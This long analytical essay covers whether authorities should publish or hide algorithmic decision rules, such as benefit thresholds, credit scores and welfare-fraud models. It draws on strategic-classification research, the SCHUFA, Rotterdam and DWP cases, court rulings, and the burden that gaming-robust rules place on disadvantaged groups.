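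No real borrower responded to these rules, and the test of creditworthiness was Prosper's own forecast, not whether people repaid. The price of opacity is also limited in what it can show about policy because it compares the same rule in public and in secret, while an authority that relied on secrecy would have little reason to raise its threshold to 70.

### When nobody can guess

Suppose instead that the agency sets its threshold at 50 and keeps it secret, and applicants know so little about the rule that nobody tries to game it. Every decision is then correct, and applicants spend nothing. A published threshold of 70 would also make every decision correct if everyone responded, but at an average cost of 0.1 per applicant. Publishing the threshold of 50 would make 20% of decisions wrong, so the price of opacity for this rule is minus 20 percentage points. It was also negative in the Kenyan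 experiment, where both kinds of rule made larger errors after publication.

A hidden threshold of 50 is also less sensitive to low guesses than a hidden threshold of 70. If everyone believed the threshold of 50 was 45, applicants would raise their scores only to 45 and the agency would correctly refuse them. If everyone believed it was 60, those between 40 and 50 would raise their scores to 60 and the agency would wrongly pay them, for an error rate of 10%.

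The agency's choice therefore depends on how many people would discover a hidden threshold and how many would respond to a published one. Suppose 10% of applicants learn the hidden threshold, regardless of their true score, and the rest do nothing.

| Share who would respond to a published rule | Errors, hidden 50 | Errors, published 50 | Errors, published 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
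| 80% | 2% | 16% | 4% |
| 95% | 2% | 19% | 1% |

Here the hidden threshold is the most accurate unless more than 90% of applicants would respond to a published one. If the hidden threshold leaked to 40% of applicants, its error rate would be 8%, and publishing a threshold of 70 would be better in the second row as well as the third. A secret rule can work well if it stays secret, but an authority that hides a rule designed for publication may end up with the drawbacks of both policies.

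### When people know last year's rule

Applicants can usually learn about a secret rule from earlier decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who know the past rules but not the current one, such as college applicants who have seen earlier cutoffs. In their model, these people respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the next one. The decision-maker learns after each decision whether it was right, and can then change the rule.

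Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. This happens because people keep responding to old rules after the decision-maker has found a better one. Suppose claimants can send either an employer's letter or a doctor's letter, and the agency has accepted only employers' letters for many years. It then starts accepting only doctors' letters without announcing the change. If γ is 0.9, claimants will give the old rule more weight than the new one for the first seven rounds, and deserving claimants will keep sending the wrong letter, which an announcement would have prevented.

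Secrecy can also make it harder for the authority to learn from its mistakes. People who know the rule and cannot pass have no reason to change their features, so the authority sees their real ones. People who have to guess the rule may change their features and still fail. If people with *k* different sets of real features could all have ended up presenting the same features, the authority cannot tell which set a refused applicant started with. Shao and colleagues show that this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about *k*.

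These results concern the worst possible sequence of cases, and they assume that some available rule would judge everyone correctly if people responded to it. They also assume that people know every past rule, so they apply better to an authority whose rules leak after a year than to one that can keep them secret indefinitely.

### When publishing makes people work harder

In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) show that a firm can gain from publishing a rule even if people then game part of it. In their model, an employer wants to hire talented workers and uses two features. One, such as training, makes people more productive. The other, such as a hobby, is only correlated with talent and takes almost no effort to fake. When the rule is secret, applicants know that training counts but not that the hobby does.

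Talented applicants who have the hobby can stand out without much training. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone can claim the hobby, so it no longer helps identify talent. Talented applicants then have to train more to stand out. If training is much easier for them than for others, only they will train enough to stand out, so the employer can identify them. If training is only slightly easier for them, both groups may train and get hired. The employer still gains if training raises productivity enough.

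This can make publishing more attractive when the hobby is a very good predictor, because that is when secrecy gives talented applicants the least reason to train. But Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the employer prefers publication, applicants prefer secrecy, because they have to make the extra effort. Both sides can gain when that effort is moderately demanding. Like other arguments for rewarding improvement, this case for publishing suits a job-training programme better than a benefit for people in need.

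### Disclosing part of a rule

An authority can also disclose part of its rule, such as which features count most or which it ignores. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker that announces a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. People begin with beliefs about how likely each rule is, then discard any outside the announced set.

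In one of the paper's examples, with its scores multiplied by 100, equal numbers of applicants score 0 and 40. Only those at 40 deserve an award. An applicant gains 1 from the award and loses 1/100 for each point added to their score. The real threshold is 50, but before any announcement, applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50 and a 70% chance that it is 70.

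| Announcement | Applicants at 0 | Applicants at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 50 | Raise to 50, wrongly paid | Raise to 50, correctly paid |
| None | Raise to 70, wrongly paid | Raise to 70, correctly paid |
| The threshold is 10 or 50 | Raise to 10, correctly refused | Raise to 50, correctly paid |

After the partial announcement, applicants think there is a two-thirds chance that 10 points will be enough. Those at 0 expect to gain about 0.57 by stopping at 10, compared with 0.50 by going to 50. Those at 40 already have more than 10, and they find it worth paying for another ten points to be sure. Every decision is correct, but only because people at 0 relied on a true statement and spent money on an attempt that was bound to fail.

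Cohen and colleagues also prove, more generally, that when a threshold is set at or above the score at which people deserve approval, publishing it in full minimises wrong refusals. With such a threshold, saying nothing never produces more wrong approvals than publishing does, provided people consider the real threshold possible. An agency most worried about refusing people in need therefore has a stronger reason to publish than one most worried about paying the wrong people.

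To choose the announcement that leads to the most accurate decisions, the agency would have to know what applicants believe about its rule. Cohen and colleagues show that finding this announcement is NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form, but they give an efficient method for cases where applicants consider every rule on a list equally likely.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes instead that people respond to uncertainty cautiously, changing their features only if they would then pass every rule in the announced set. For example, if a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, candidates who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both.

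In one simulation, the best single published rule was right in 88.4% of cases. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when the decision-maker announced two possible rules and to 99.2% when it announced three. Each rule could only separate people with a straight line, but people who wanted to change their features had to satisfy all the rules at once, which let the decision-maker exclude unqualified people more precisely.

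Announcing more possible rules does not always help, because it discourages deserving people as well as undeserving ones. If the authority publishes the weights but gives only a range for the threshold, the effect is the same as making gaming harder. This may make decisions more accurate, but never more accurate than the best rule of that kind would be if nobody gamed it.

Hikri and Rosenfeld also simulated responses to a rule for predicting employment from survey records in Alabama. Accuracy rose as they allowed more uncertainty about the weights, then levelled off. When they designed a rule for full disclosure and made it vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. They conclude that neither full secrecy nor full disclosure is generally best, and that a regulator could limit how vague a decision-maker may be.

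Whether a partial announcement works may depend on people's attitude to risk. In the example with thresholds of 10 and 50, a cautious applicant at 0 would raise their score to 50, and the agency would wrongly pay them. The announcement would then do no better than publishing the threshold, even though it made every decision correct for risk-neutral applicants.

### What outsiders can work out

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, kept its scoring formula secret for many years. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* explains that a low score can cost someone a flat, a credit card or an internet contract. In 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate them, so that researchers could reverse-engineer the formula. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reported that the campaign led to more than 30,000 requests but only about 3,000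 donations.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, journalists who analysed the donated records found that older people, women and people who moved house less often tended to have better scores. They also found that SCHUFA had used four versions of the score since 1997. Some people had poor scores even though their records contained nothing negative.

But the campaign had not recovered the formula when it published these results, and could not say exactly how each factor affected a score. Its donors were volunteers and may not have been typical. SCHUFA also began giving people much less data after new EU privacy rules took effect in May 2018, which made later donations unusable.

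The campaign aimed to expose errors and bias, not to help people game the score, and its results would not have helped them much to do so. People cannot change their age, and a borrower who learned that moving house might lower a score would not know by how much. Ghalme and colleagues worry about this kind of partial knowledge, and they cite the campaign as an example of people trying to learn a hidden rule.

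A single threshold would be much easier to discover. Suppose an adviser has handled 100 benefit claims with known scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The gap between the highest score that failed and the lowest that succeeded will typically be about two points. The adviser can tell new clients to aim for the lowest successful score, while applicants without an adviser still have to guess.

SCHUFA has since published a new score, which runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria. It has been available since March 2026. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score, but ntv's *Bericht* (2026) says the company still works with scores consumers cannot see. SCHUFA says about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores now use the new one.

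ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden for new hearings on how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring. Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reports that since 20 November the company has had to disclose what influences its score most.

### How an agency could find out

An agency could start by asking a random sample of applicants what score they think they need and what they think would raise their own. It would have to promise not to use the answers in its decisions. If most guesses were slightly too low, hiding a gaming-robust threshold would shut out many deserving people. If most applicants had no idea, a hidden threshold of 50 might work well.

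The scores would show whether people were acting on their beliefs about the threshold. A cluster just above the hidden threshold would suggest that it had leaked, much as the break at 47 revealed cheating in Colombia. If the threshold was 70, a cluster at 60 would suggest that many people were aiming for the wrong number. The lack of a cluster would be harder to interpret, because people might be leaving their scores alone or each guessing a different threshold.

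The agency could also test how easy its rule is to discover. It could give one team of researchers the information an ordinary claimant could collect, and another team the case files of a large advice firm, with names removed. Each team would predict the agency's decisions on new cases. If the second team did well after 100 cases, the agency should expect advisers to learn the rule soon.

None of this would show whether the decisions were right. Independent inspectors would have to check that, as in a trial of disclosure. They should count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, because secrecy can reduce one while increasing the other.

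To measure the price of opacity, which is the error added by keeping a rule secret, the agency would use the same rule everywhere and publish it in only some randomly chosen districts. To choose a policy, it should compare the best rule it could keep secret with the best one it could publish, such as a hidden threshold of 50 and a published one of 70. If the hidden rule wrongly paid 6% of applicants and the published one wrongly refused 3%, publishing would be more accurate. The agency might still prefer secrecy if it considered a wrong refusal more than twice as bad as a wrong payment, or if applicants spent a lot to reach 70.

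A hidden rule may become less accurate over the years as people discover it. SCHUFA could use its gradual changeover to study this with real borrowers, by comparing how well its published and hidden scores predict missed payments over time. It would need to account for differences between the lenders that had switched and those that had not.

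## Whether secrecy serves the public or the officials

A benefit agency that warns of gaming might also be embarrassed by publishing its rule. Secrecy protects public money if the rule works well, but it protects the officials who chose the rule if it is biased or hardly works. In either case, the officials can cite gaming as their reason for refusing to publish.

### Officials as agents of the public

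Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this conflict with an idea from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has its own interests and knows things about the work that the principal cannot see. Here the public is the principal, and its agents include public authorities. Private employers, landlords and lenders are also agents because they have legal duties to the public, such as not discriminating.

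Officials who design or buy a rule bear the cost of making it more accurate, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on the person it affects. They may therefore put in too little effort, or concentrate on mistakes that people notice. Newspapers will report that a defendant released before trial committed another crime, but few people hear about a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily.

Officials also have their own reasons to resist disclosure. It can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of its benefits go to other people. If claimants learn what counts, some will correct an error or become entitled to an award, and the agency will have to pay them. Cofone and Strandburg argue, without assuming bad faith, that officials have reasons to exaggerate the danger of gaming, so nobody should just take their word for it.

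Automating a decision does not remove the problem. Amazon once built a tool to screen job applications and trained it on its hiring history, which was biased against women, and the tool was biased too. Discretion had moved from the recruiters to the tool's designers, whose choices outsiders were less likely to see.

### Error rates as warning signs

Cofone and Strandburg would require authorities to publish an error profile for any algorithm that makes important decisions. The profile would show how often the algorithm makes each kind of mistake, overall and for different groups. A benefit agency, for example, would report its wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, and how often each group received a favourable decision.

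An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. A rule that is wrong about 10% of people could be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up just over a fifth of the population. Two groups can also have the same error rate but different kinds of mistake. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but it more often overstated the risk for black defendants and understated it for white ones.

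A rule can make one kind of error far more often than another without officials having done anything wrong. Refusing food stamps to a family that needs them probably does more harm than giving them to one that doesn't, so a good rule might make many more wrong payments than wrong refusals. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose a presumption in favor of disclosure that the authority can rebut. If the pattern of errors looks bad, the authority would have to explain why, and if it had no good explanation, it would have to disclose more about the rule.

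Cofone and Strandburg argue that an authority can estimate its error rates without knowing what everyone deserved, by reviewing a sample of cases more carefully. They add that an authority with no estimate should not be using the rule. Even without an estimate, it can count how many people in each group it refused.

The error profile also helps outsiders judge whether a fear of gaming is believable.

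| Error profile | What it suggests about the rule | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind | Officials probably designed it well | Usually weak, because accurate rules tend to be hard to game |
| Many errors of both kinds | Officials should justify using it at all | Weak, because there is little accuracy to protect |
| Moderate, mostly wrong payments | Officials tolerate wrong payments | Doubtful, because gaming causes the same kind of error |
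| Moderate, mostly wrong refusals | Officials try hard to avoid wrong payments | More believable, although disclosure could also help people correct wrong refusals |
| Moderate, but worse for a disadvantaged group | Officials may have neglected that group | Often weaker than the case for exposing and fixing the rule |

Cofone and Strandburg are too quick to dismiss gaming when a rule is very inaccurate. A fraud check that works no better than chance still catches some fraud as long as nobody can predict whom it will select, and publishing it would let fraudsters avoid it. But the agency could catch just as much by choosing claims at random, which requires no secret formula, so protecting such a rule is still a poor reason for secrecy.

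Publishing error rates should give people very little help with gaming. If the agency reports that it wrongly refuses 8% of deserving applicants, nobody learns the threshold or which features count. Figures for separate groups reveal slightly more. A gang that learned the agency checks older applicants more often could use identities stolen from younger people. Cofone and Strandburg see no legitimate risk in publishing such figures. The stolen-identity case is a narrow exception, and an agency could reduce the risk by reporting on broad groups.

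### What Rotterdam's model contained

For Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), journalists spent two years making more than 100 freedom of information requests about welfare-fraud algorithms in a dozen countries. Authorities had typically resisted such requests by saying that disclosure would increase fraud or expose proprietary technology. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It later handed over the model as well, when it faced possible court action.

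The model used 315 pieces of information to score the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. The journalists found that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts told them that it performed little better than random selection. Recipients could hardly change some of the inputs, such as their age and the length of their last relationship, to lower their scores.

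The other cities' models may have been better. But if Rotterdam had also refused to disclose its model, it could have cited the same fear of fraud, and outsiders would not have known how little accuracy there was to protect.

### The British model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began taking these requests online, fraud rose quickly. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the National Audit Office counted 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

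In 2021 the department introduced a machine learning model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. The riskiest requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee also receives some randomly chosen requests, without being told which are which. This lets the department compare the model's selections with random ones.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a transparency record for its *Universal Credit Advances Model* in December 2025. Central government departments must publish such records, but the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets them leave out information that might allow "gaming" of a process. DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law enforcement exemption.

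Some of those fields might help a fraudster. A description of the datasets, for instance, could show which details the department checks. Knowing the model's version number or how much data the department used to develop it seems unlikely to help anyone improve a false claim. Details of data storage might interest a hacker, but that is a security risk, not a gaming risk. The department cannot claim to be protecting a supplier's trade secrets because, according to the record, no outside company was involved.

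The department also withheld how often it uses the model, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest people the model stops. Trendall reports that Sir Peter Schofield, the department's top official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that employees had rejected about 7,000 requests over three years after the model flagged them. Employees would have approved half of the flagged requests if the model had flagged 14,000, and nine out of ten if it had flagged 70,000.

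Schofield also disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in those three years. That is an average of less than £1.7 million a year, from a scheme that paid out £0.8 billion in 2024–25. The department did not tell Trendall's sister publication whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost.

### The department's defence

The department says the model is about three times as good at finding risky requests as random selection. Until it introduced the model and other automated checks, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. The £5 million does not include the time officials and claimants have saved by avoiding those appointments.

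It also points to safeguards beyond the employee's review. Claimants can appeal a refusal or make another request, and a refusal does not automatically end the main claim. When the model flags a request that an employee then approves, the delay is typically one day longer than for requests approved automatically.

Fraud has also fallen. The department estimates that fraud in advances cost between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, so the fall may have been small. According to the transparency record, the model helped to more than halve the original problem. Schofield's letter suggests it played a modest part, since he said improvements to the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud than the model had caught directly.

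### Who the model flags

The department at first refused to publish its analysis of whether the model treated people fairly, saying that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates" (quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*). In July 2025 it published a fairness assessment. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found "minimal concerns of discrimination" but said that the department would retrain the model.

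Trendall reports that the assessment found the model was more likely to flag foreign nationals than British ones, but employees rejected about the same share of flagged requests from both groups. The model was also more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, and those referrals were less likely to be correct.

The result for age is the clearer sign of a badly fitted model, because the model flagged one group more often and its flags for that group were more often wrong. Equal rejection rates suggest that the flags were about as accurate for foreigners as for British people, but a larger share of honest foreigners still had to wait. If the model flags 40 of every 1,000 foreign applicants and 20 of every 1,000 British ones, and employees reject a tenth of those flagged in each group, it delays 36 foreign and 18 British applicants whom the department goes on to pay.

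Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department had enough data to test fully. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, that gap would itself count against the department.

More recent disclosures have added little. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were upheld, and how results differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It said the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and that fraud across all benefits had fallen to 2.2% from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22. The advances model refers requests to an employee for a payment decision, so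 the statement could be accurate and still leave out everyone the model flagged.

The department is extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to help choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. The department again said that staff would make all the decisions.

### How courts have weighed secrecy

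A Dutch court considered the gaming argument in February 2020. The government had used a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to combine records from many public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. It had used the system only in neighbourhoods it considered troubled. Civil society groups sued, and the government refused to reveal the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. It also did not give the judges enough information to check how the system worked.

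The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough and the law lacked safeguards to make up for this. The government lost largely because nobody independent could check its claims. The court did not say that the government had to publish the whole model, or that its fear of gaming was unfounded.

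The Spanish Supreme Court dealt with different reasons for secrecy in September 2025. Electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting eligible customers, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and the risk of cyberattacks, and two lower courts agreed.

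The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It gave great weight to the public's interest in checking software that decides who gets a social benefit, and did not think the government's reasons justified a complete refusal. The conditions for the discount were already public, so gaming was not the issue. Civio wanted to know whether the program applied them correctly. The judgment is a strong precedent for disclosing programs that apply published rules, but a weaker one for disclosing a fraud score.

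The EU Court of Justice considered a trade secret claim in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested she might not pay. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it said its method was a trade secret.

The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

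Telling people what would have changed the result could help them game the score, but the court was not asked to weigh that risk. EU data protection law lets countries restrict the right to this information to prevent crime or protect social security, so a benefit agency could still have grounds to refuse. The court's procedure would also suit claims that disclosure enables gaming. Cofone and Strandburg cite the case to support letting a trusted third party examine what a decision-maker wants to keep from the public.

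### When secrecy protects public money

Officials can have selfish reasons for secrecy and still be right that it helps the public. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule is sometimes the best available, because a rule that was accurate, fair and hard to game would be too difficult or expensive to build.

The British figures allow a rough estimate of what publication could cost. The advances model is now about three times as good as random selection. If publication made it no better than random, the department would lose two thirds of its direct savings, or at most about £1.1 million a year, assuming the 2024–25 comparison with random selection holds for all three years. If fraudsters learned to avoid the model so well that it did worse than chance, the department could switch to random checks and lose no more than that.

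The better argument for secrecy, however, is that the model also deters fraud, which the direct savings don't include. If publication brought back fraud on the scale that followed the launch of the online service, the loss could be many times £1.1 million. Nobody outside the department can estimate that risk, so an independent check is important.

A confidential auditor could examine the full model and publish only the conclusions. The public would learn whether the model works, whether it treats groups fairly and whether the redactions are necessary, while fraudsters would learn little they could use. This would answer much of the objection in the SyRI case. But an auditor that depends on the department for its next contract may be reluctant to criticise it, so Cofone and Strandburg say it matters who pays the auditor. An audit also does little to help a claimant who needs to know why the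 model keeps flagging her.

Britain has no such check on its transparency records. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's sister publication that people can challenge a refusal under the Freedom of Information Act, but have no similar way to challenge a redaction in a transparency record. Departments therefore risk "marking their own homework". Someone could request the missing information separately and appeal a refusal, but a member of the public would then have to test the department's reasons.

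### Evidence that would justify a refusal

An authority could justify each redaction separately. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if the rule relies on a loose proxy, the information concerns something people can change, changing it is worthwhile for them, and the change is neither an improvement nor a correction. A list of the details that raise a fraud score might meet all four conditions, but a version number would not.

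The department could also run a test in which two teams write false requests for advances and submit them to a copy of the model. One team would see only the public record, while the other would also see the withheld fields. If the first team got 30% of its requests past the model and the second got 60%, the department would have good evidence for secrecy. If both got about 30% through, it would have very little. Repeating the test with one withheld field at a time would show which ones mattered.

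The department's random checks of real claims offer evidence of whether fraudsters exploited its fairness assessment. The assessment, published in July 2025, showed that the model was less likely to flag British people and people under 35. If fraudsters used this information, fraud among randomly checked requests should since have shifted towards those groups. The model does not choose these requests, so retraining it would not directly distort the comparison, although other changes to the benefit system might. If there was no such shift, the department's original reason for withholding the assessment would look weak.

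To show that the secrecy is justified, the department would also have to publish how many requests the model flags, how many of the flagged requests employees reject, and the same figures for requests checked at random. It may fear that fraudsters would take more risks if they knew how rarely it checks, but it could publish the figures a year late or let an auditor verify them. It should also compare the savings with the cost of running the model.

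Some reasons for secrecy also expire. Once the department replaces the current model with a retrained one, it could publish the old version, unless it can show an auditor which parts would still help someone deceive the new one.

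## Who pays for a gaming-robust rule

The benefit agency's published threshold of 70 made every decision correct, but only because deserving people with true scores between 50 and 70 took on the burden of making themselves look needier than they were.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) criticised earlier research for judging rules only by their accuracy and ignoring the burden they place on the people they govern. The paper proposed a way to measure this burden and proved that, under certain assumptions, a decision-maker who becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming must increase it.

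### Measuring the burden

The social burden of a rule *f* is

*B*(*f*) is the average, over people who deserve to be accepted, of the lowest cost *c*(*x*, *x*′) of moving from their features *x* to some *x*′ that *f* accepts.

The social burden is the average cost to deserving applicants of reaching the threshold, counting those who already pass as zero. With a threshold of 70, two in five deserving applicants fall short, and reaching 70 costs them an average of 0.5 of the award's value. The social burden is therefore 0.2 of the award's value.

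The measure includes the cost of passing even for people who would give up rather than bear it. Milli and colleagues defined it this way because they doubt that people respond perfectly and did not want the measure to assume that they do.

Their proof relies on how likely someone with given features is to deserve a favorable decision. They assume that changing one's features to raise this likelihood takes money or effort, that a larger increase takes more, and that lowering the likelihood takes none. Going bankrupt, for instance, is easier than paying back loans.

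As in Hardt and colleagues' model, every rule then works like a threshold, here on this likelihood, because people who need to change go no further than they must. If nobody gamed the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 50%, which accepts everyone who is more likely than not to deserve a yes. Once people respond, some whose original likelihood was below 50% get in too. A lower threshold would let in more of them, so the decision-maker can improve on the 50% threshold only by raising it. Deserving people who fall below the higher threshold must then change more to pass.

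The benefit example shows the same pattern.

| Published threshold | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20%, all wrong payments | 0 |
| 60 | 10%, all wrong payments | 0.05 |
| 70 | None | 0.20 |
| 80 | 10%, all wrong refusals | 0.45 |

A threshold above 70 is worse for both the agency and deserving applicants, so the reasonable choices lie between 50 and 70. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden that a threshold of 70 would.

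Milli and colleagues argue that decision-makers will often do best somewhere between the two extremes. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid may find it very hard to change their features, but people who game the rule tie up scarce supplies. A decision-maker could also raise the threshold gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

They also favour thresholds that officials would have no reason to change after seeing how people responded. In the benefit example, these thresholds range from 60 to 70. The agency that kept retraining its rule stopped at 60, the least burdensome threshold in that range.

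Under other assumptions about the effort of changing features, greater accuracy can come with less burden. In simulations by Hikri and Rosenfeld, the effort depended on how far people moved their features, whether or not the move made them look more deserving. Announcing three possible rules made decisions more accurate than publishing the best single rule. It also imposed less burden, because the decision-maker did not need to make the real rule as strict.

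### When one group pays more

Now suppose that adding *d* points costs some applicants twice as much, *d*/10, perhaps because they have less free time or live far from the offices that issue the documents they need. At a threshold of 70, their social burden is 0.4. Those with true scores between 50 and 60 would have to spend more than the award is worth, so they do not try. The agency therefore wrongly refuses a fifth of the group's deserving members.

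Milli and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same features but every change is κ times as burdensome for one of them, the difference in their burdens is κ − 1 times the smaller burden. Here κ is 2, so making the rule more robust by raising the threshold from 60 to 70 widens the difference from 0.05 to 0.20.

A group can be at a disadvantage even when changes are equally hard for everyone. Careless job applicants tend to make grammatical mistakes, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language. If an employer treats mistakes as a sign of carelessness, well-qualified non-native speakers will start further below the threshold than equally qualified native speakers.

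Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months as having defaulted. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best interest rates. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so more of them would have to raise their scores to reach 58.

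The researchers then assumed a fixed cost for each point and calculated the burden at every threshold. The gap between black and white borrowers widened as the threshold rose, and did so faster when each point cost more or when the cost was higher for black borrowers. The study used real scores and repayments but assumed the costs, so it shows which group would bear more of the burden but not how large that burden would be.

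If one measures what people gain or lose after they respond to the rule, the trade-off with accuracy remains, but the gap between groups need not keep growing. Nobody can lose more than the value of the award, because people give up when passing would take more than the award is worth.

### Errors that favour the better-off

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, by Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, looks at the mistakes a decision-maker makes when it must apply one rule to two groups and one group can game the rule more easily than the other. The law often forbids separate rules, especially for groups defined by race or another protected characteristic.

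In the benefit example, the ideal threshold is 70 for applicants with ordinary costs and 60 for those with double costs. A single threshold has to fall in this range.

| Threshold | Ordinary-cost applicants wrongly paid | Double-cost applicants wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | None |
| 65 | 5% | 5% |
| 70 | None | 10% |

If the groups are the same size, the agency makes the same total number of mistakes at each threshold, so its choice of threshold decides only who benefits and who loses. Hu and colleagues prove that, even when people can change several features, any sensible rule can wrongly accept only members of the group that can change its features more easily and wrongly refuse only members of the other group.

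One remedy is to subsidize the second group's costs. If the agency keeps its threshold at 70 and pays half of what these applicants spend, the two groups face equal costs and every decision is correct. But the result is different if the threshold was originally 60 and the subsidy encourages the agency to raise it to 70.

Before the subsidy, an applicant from the double-cost group with a true score of 55 spent 0.5 to reach the threshold of 60. Afterwards, she spends 0.75 to reach the new threshold of 70, even though the agency pays half. Someone in the same group at 65 used to pass without spending anything and now spends 0.25. Applicants with ordinary costs face the higher threshold too and get no subsidy. The agency no longer makes any mistakes, but no applicant in either group is better off and many are worse off.

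Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the decision-maker chooses the subsidy and the threshold together and accounts for the subsidy's cost. In their main example, with scores rescaled to 0–100, the decision-maker pays about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the threshold from about 40 to 55. Before the subsidy, it judged everyone in that group correctly, but now it wrongly refuses those between 30 and 35. In another example, both groups lose even though the decision-maker considers a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong acceptance.

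A decision-maker can avoid this effect of subsidies by promising not to tighten the standard when it offers help. For example, a benefit agency could pay for medical reports or send staff to help people fill in forms without changing the threshold.

### Attempts to share the burden

Many fairness methods require a rule to accept the same share of each group. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that this does not equalise burdens, because the people it rejects in one group may be much further below the threshold than those it rejects in the other.

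They tested this on census-type records of about 251,000 Californians, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. They assumed that black people paid twice as much as white people for the same change.

| Rule | Accuracy | Extra burden on black people |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 84% | 2.23 |
| Limit on the burden gap | 82% | 0.04 |

Requiring equal acceptance rates reduced the gap only to 1.12. With the limit on the burden gap, the rule's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for black people than for white people. On credit scores, a similar limit reduced accuracy from 88% to 86%. These rules used a separate threshold for each race, which may be illegal. The decision-maker also has to know roughly how fast costs rise for each group. Keswani and Celis suggest learning this from how rejected people behave, but warn that measurement errors would weaken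 the remedy.

Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, instead aim to minimize the error rate of the worst-off group. In the benefit example, they would choose a threshold of 65, where the agency misclassifies 5% of each group. Their method is efficient when there are only a few groups and costs are separable.

Fairness requirements can also encourage gaming. In an experiment in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, fairness requirements led a firm to lower its threshold for the disadvantaged group, which made gaming worthwhile for more of that group's unqualified members.

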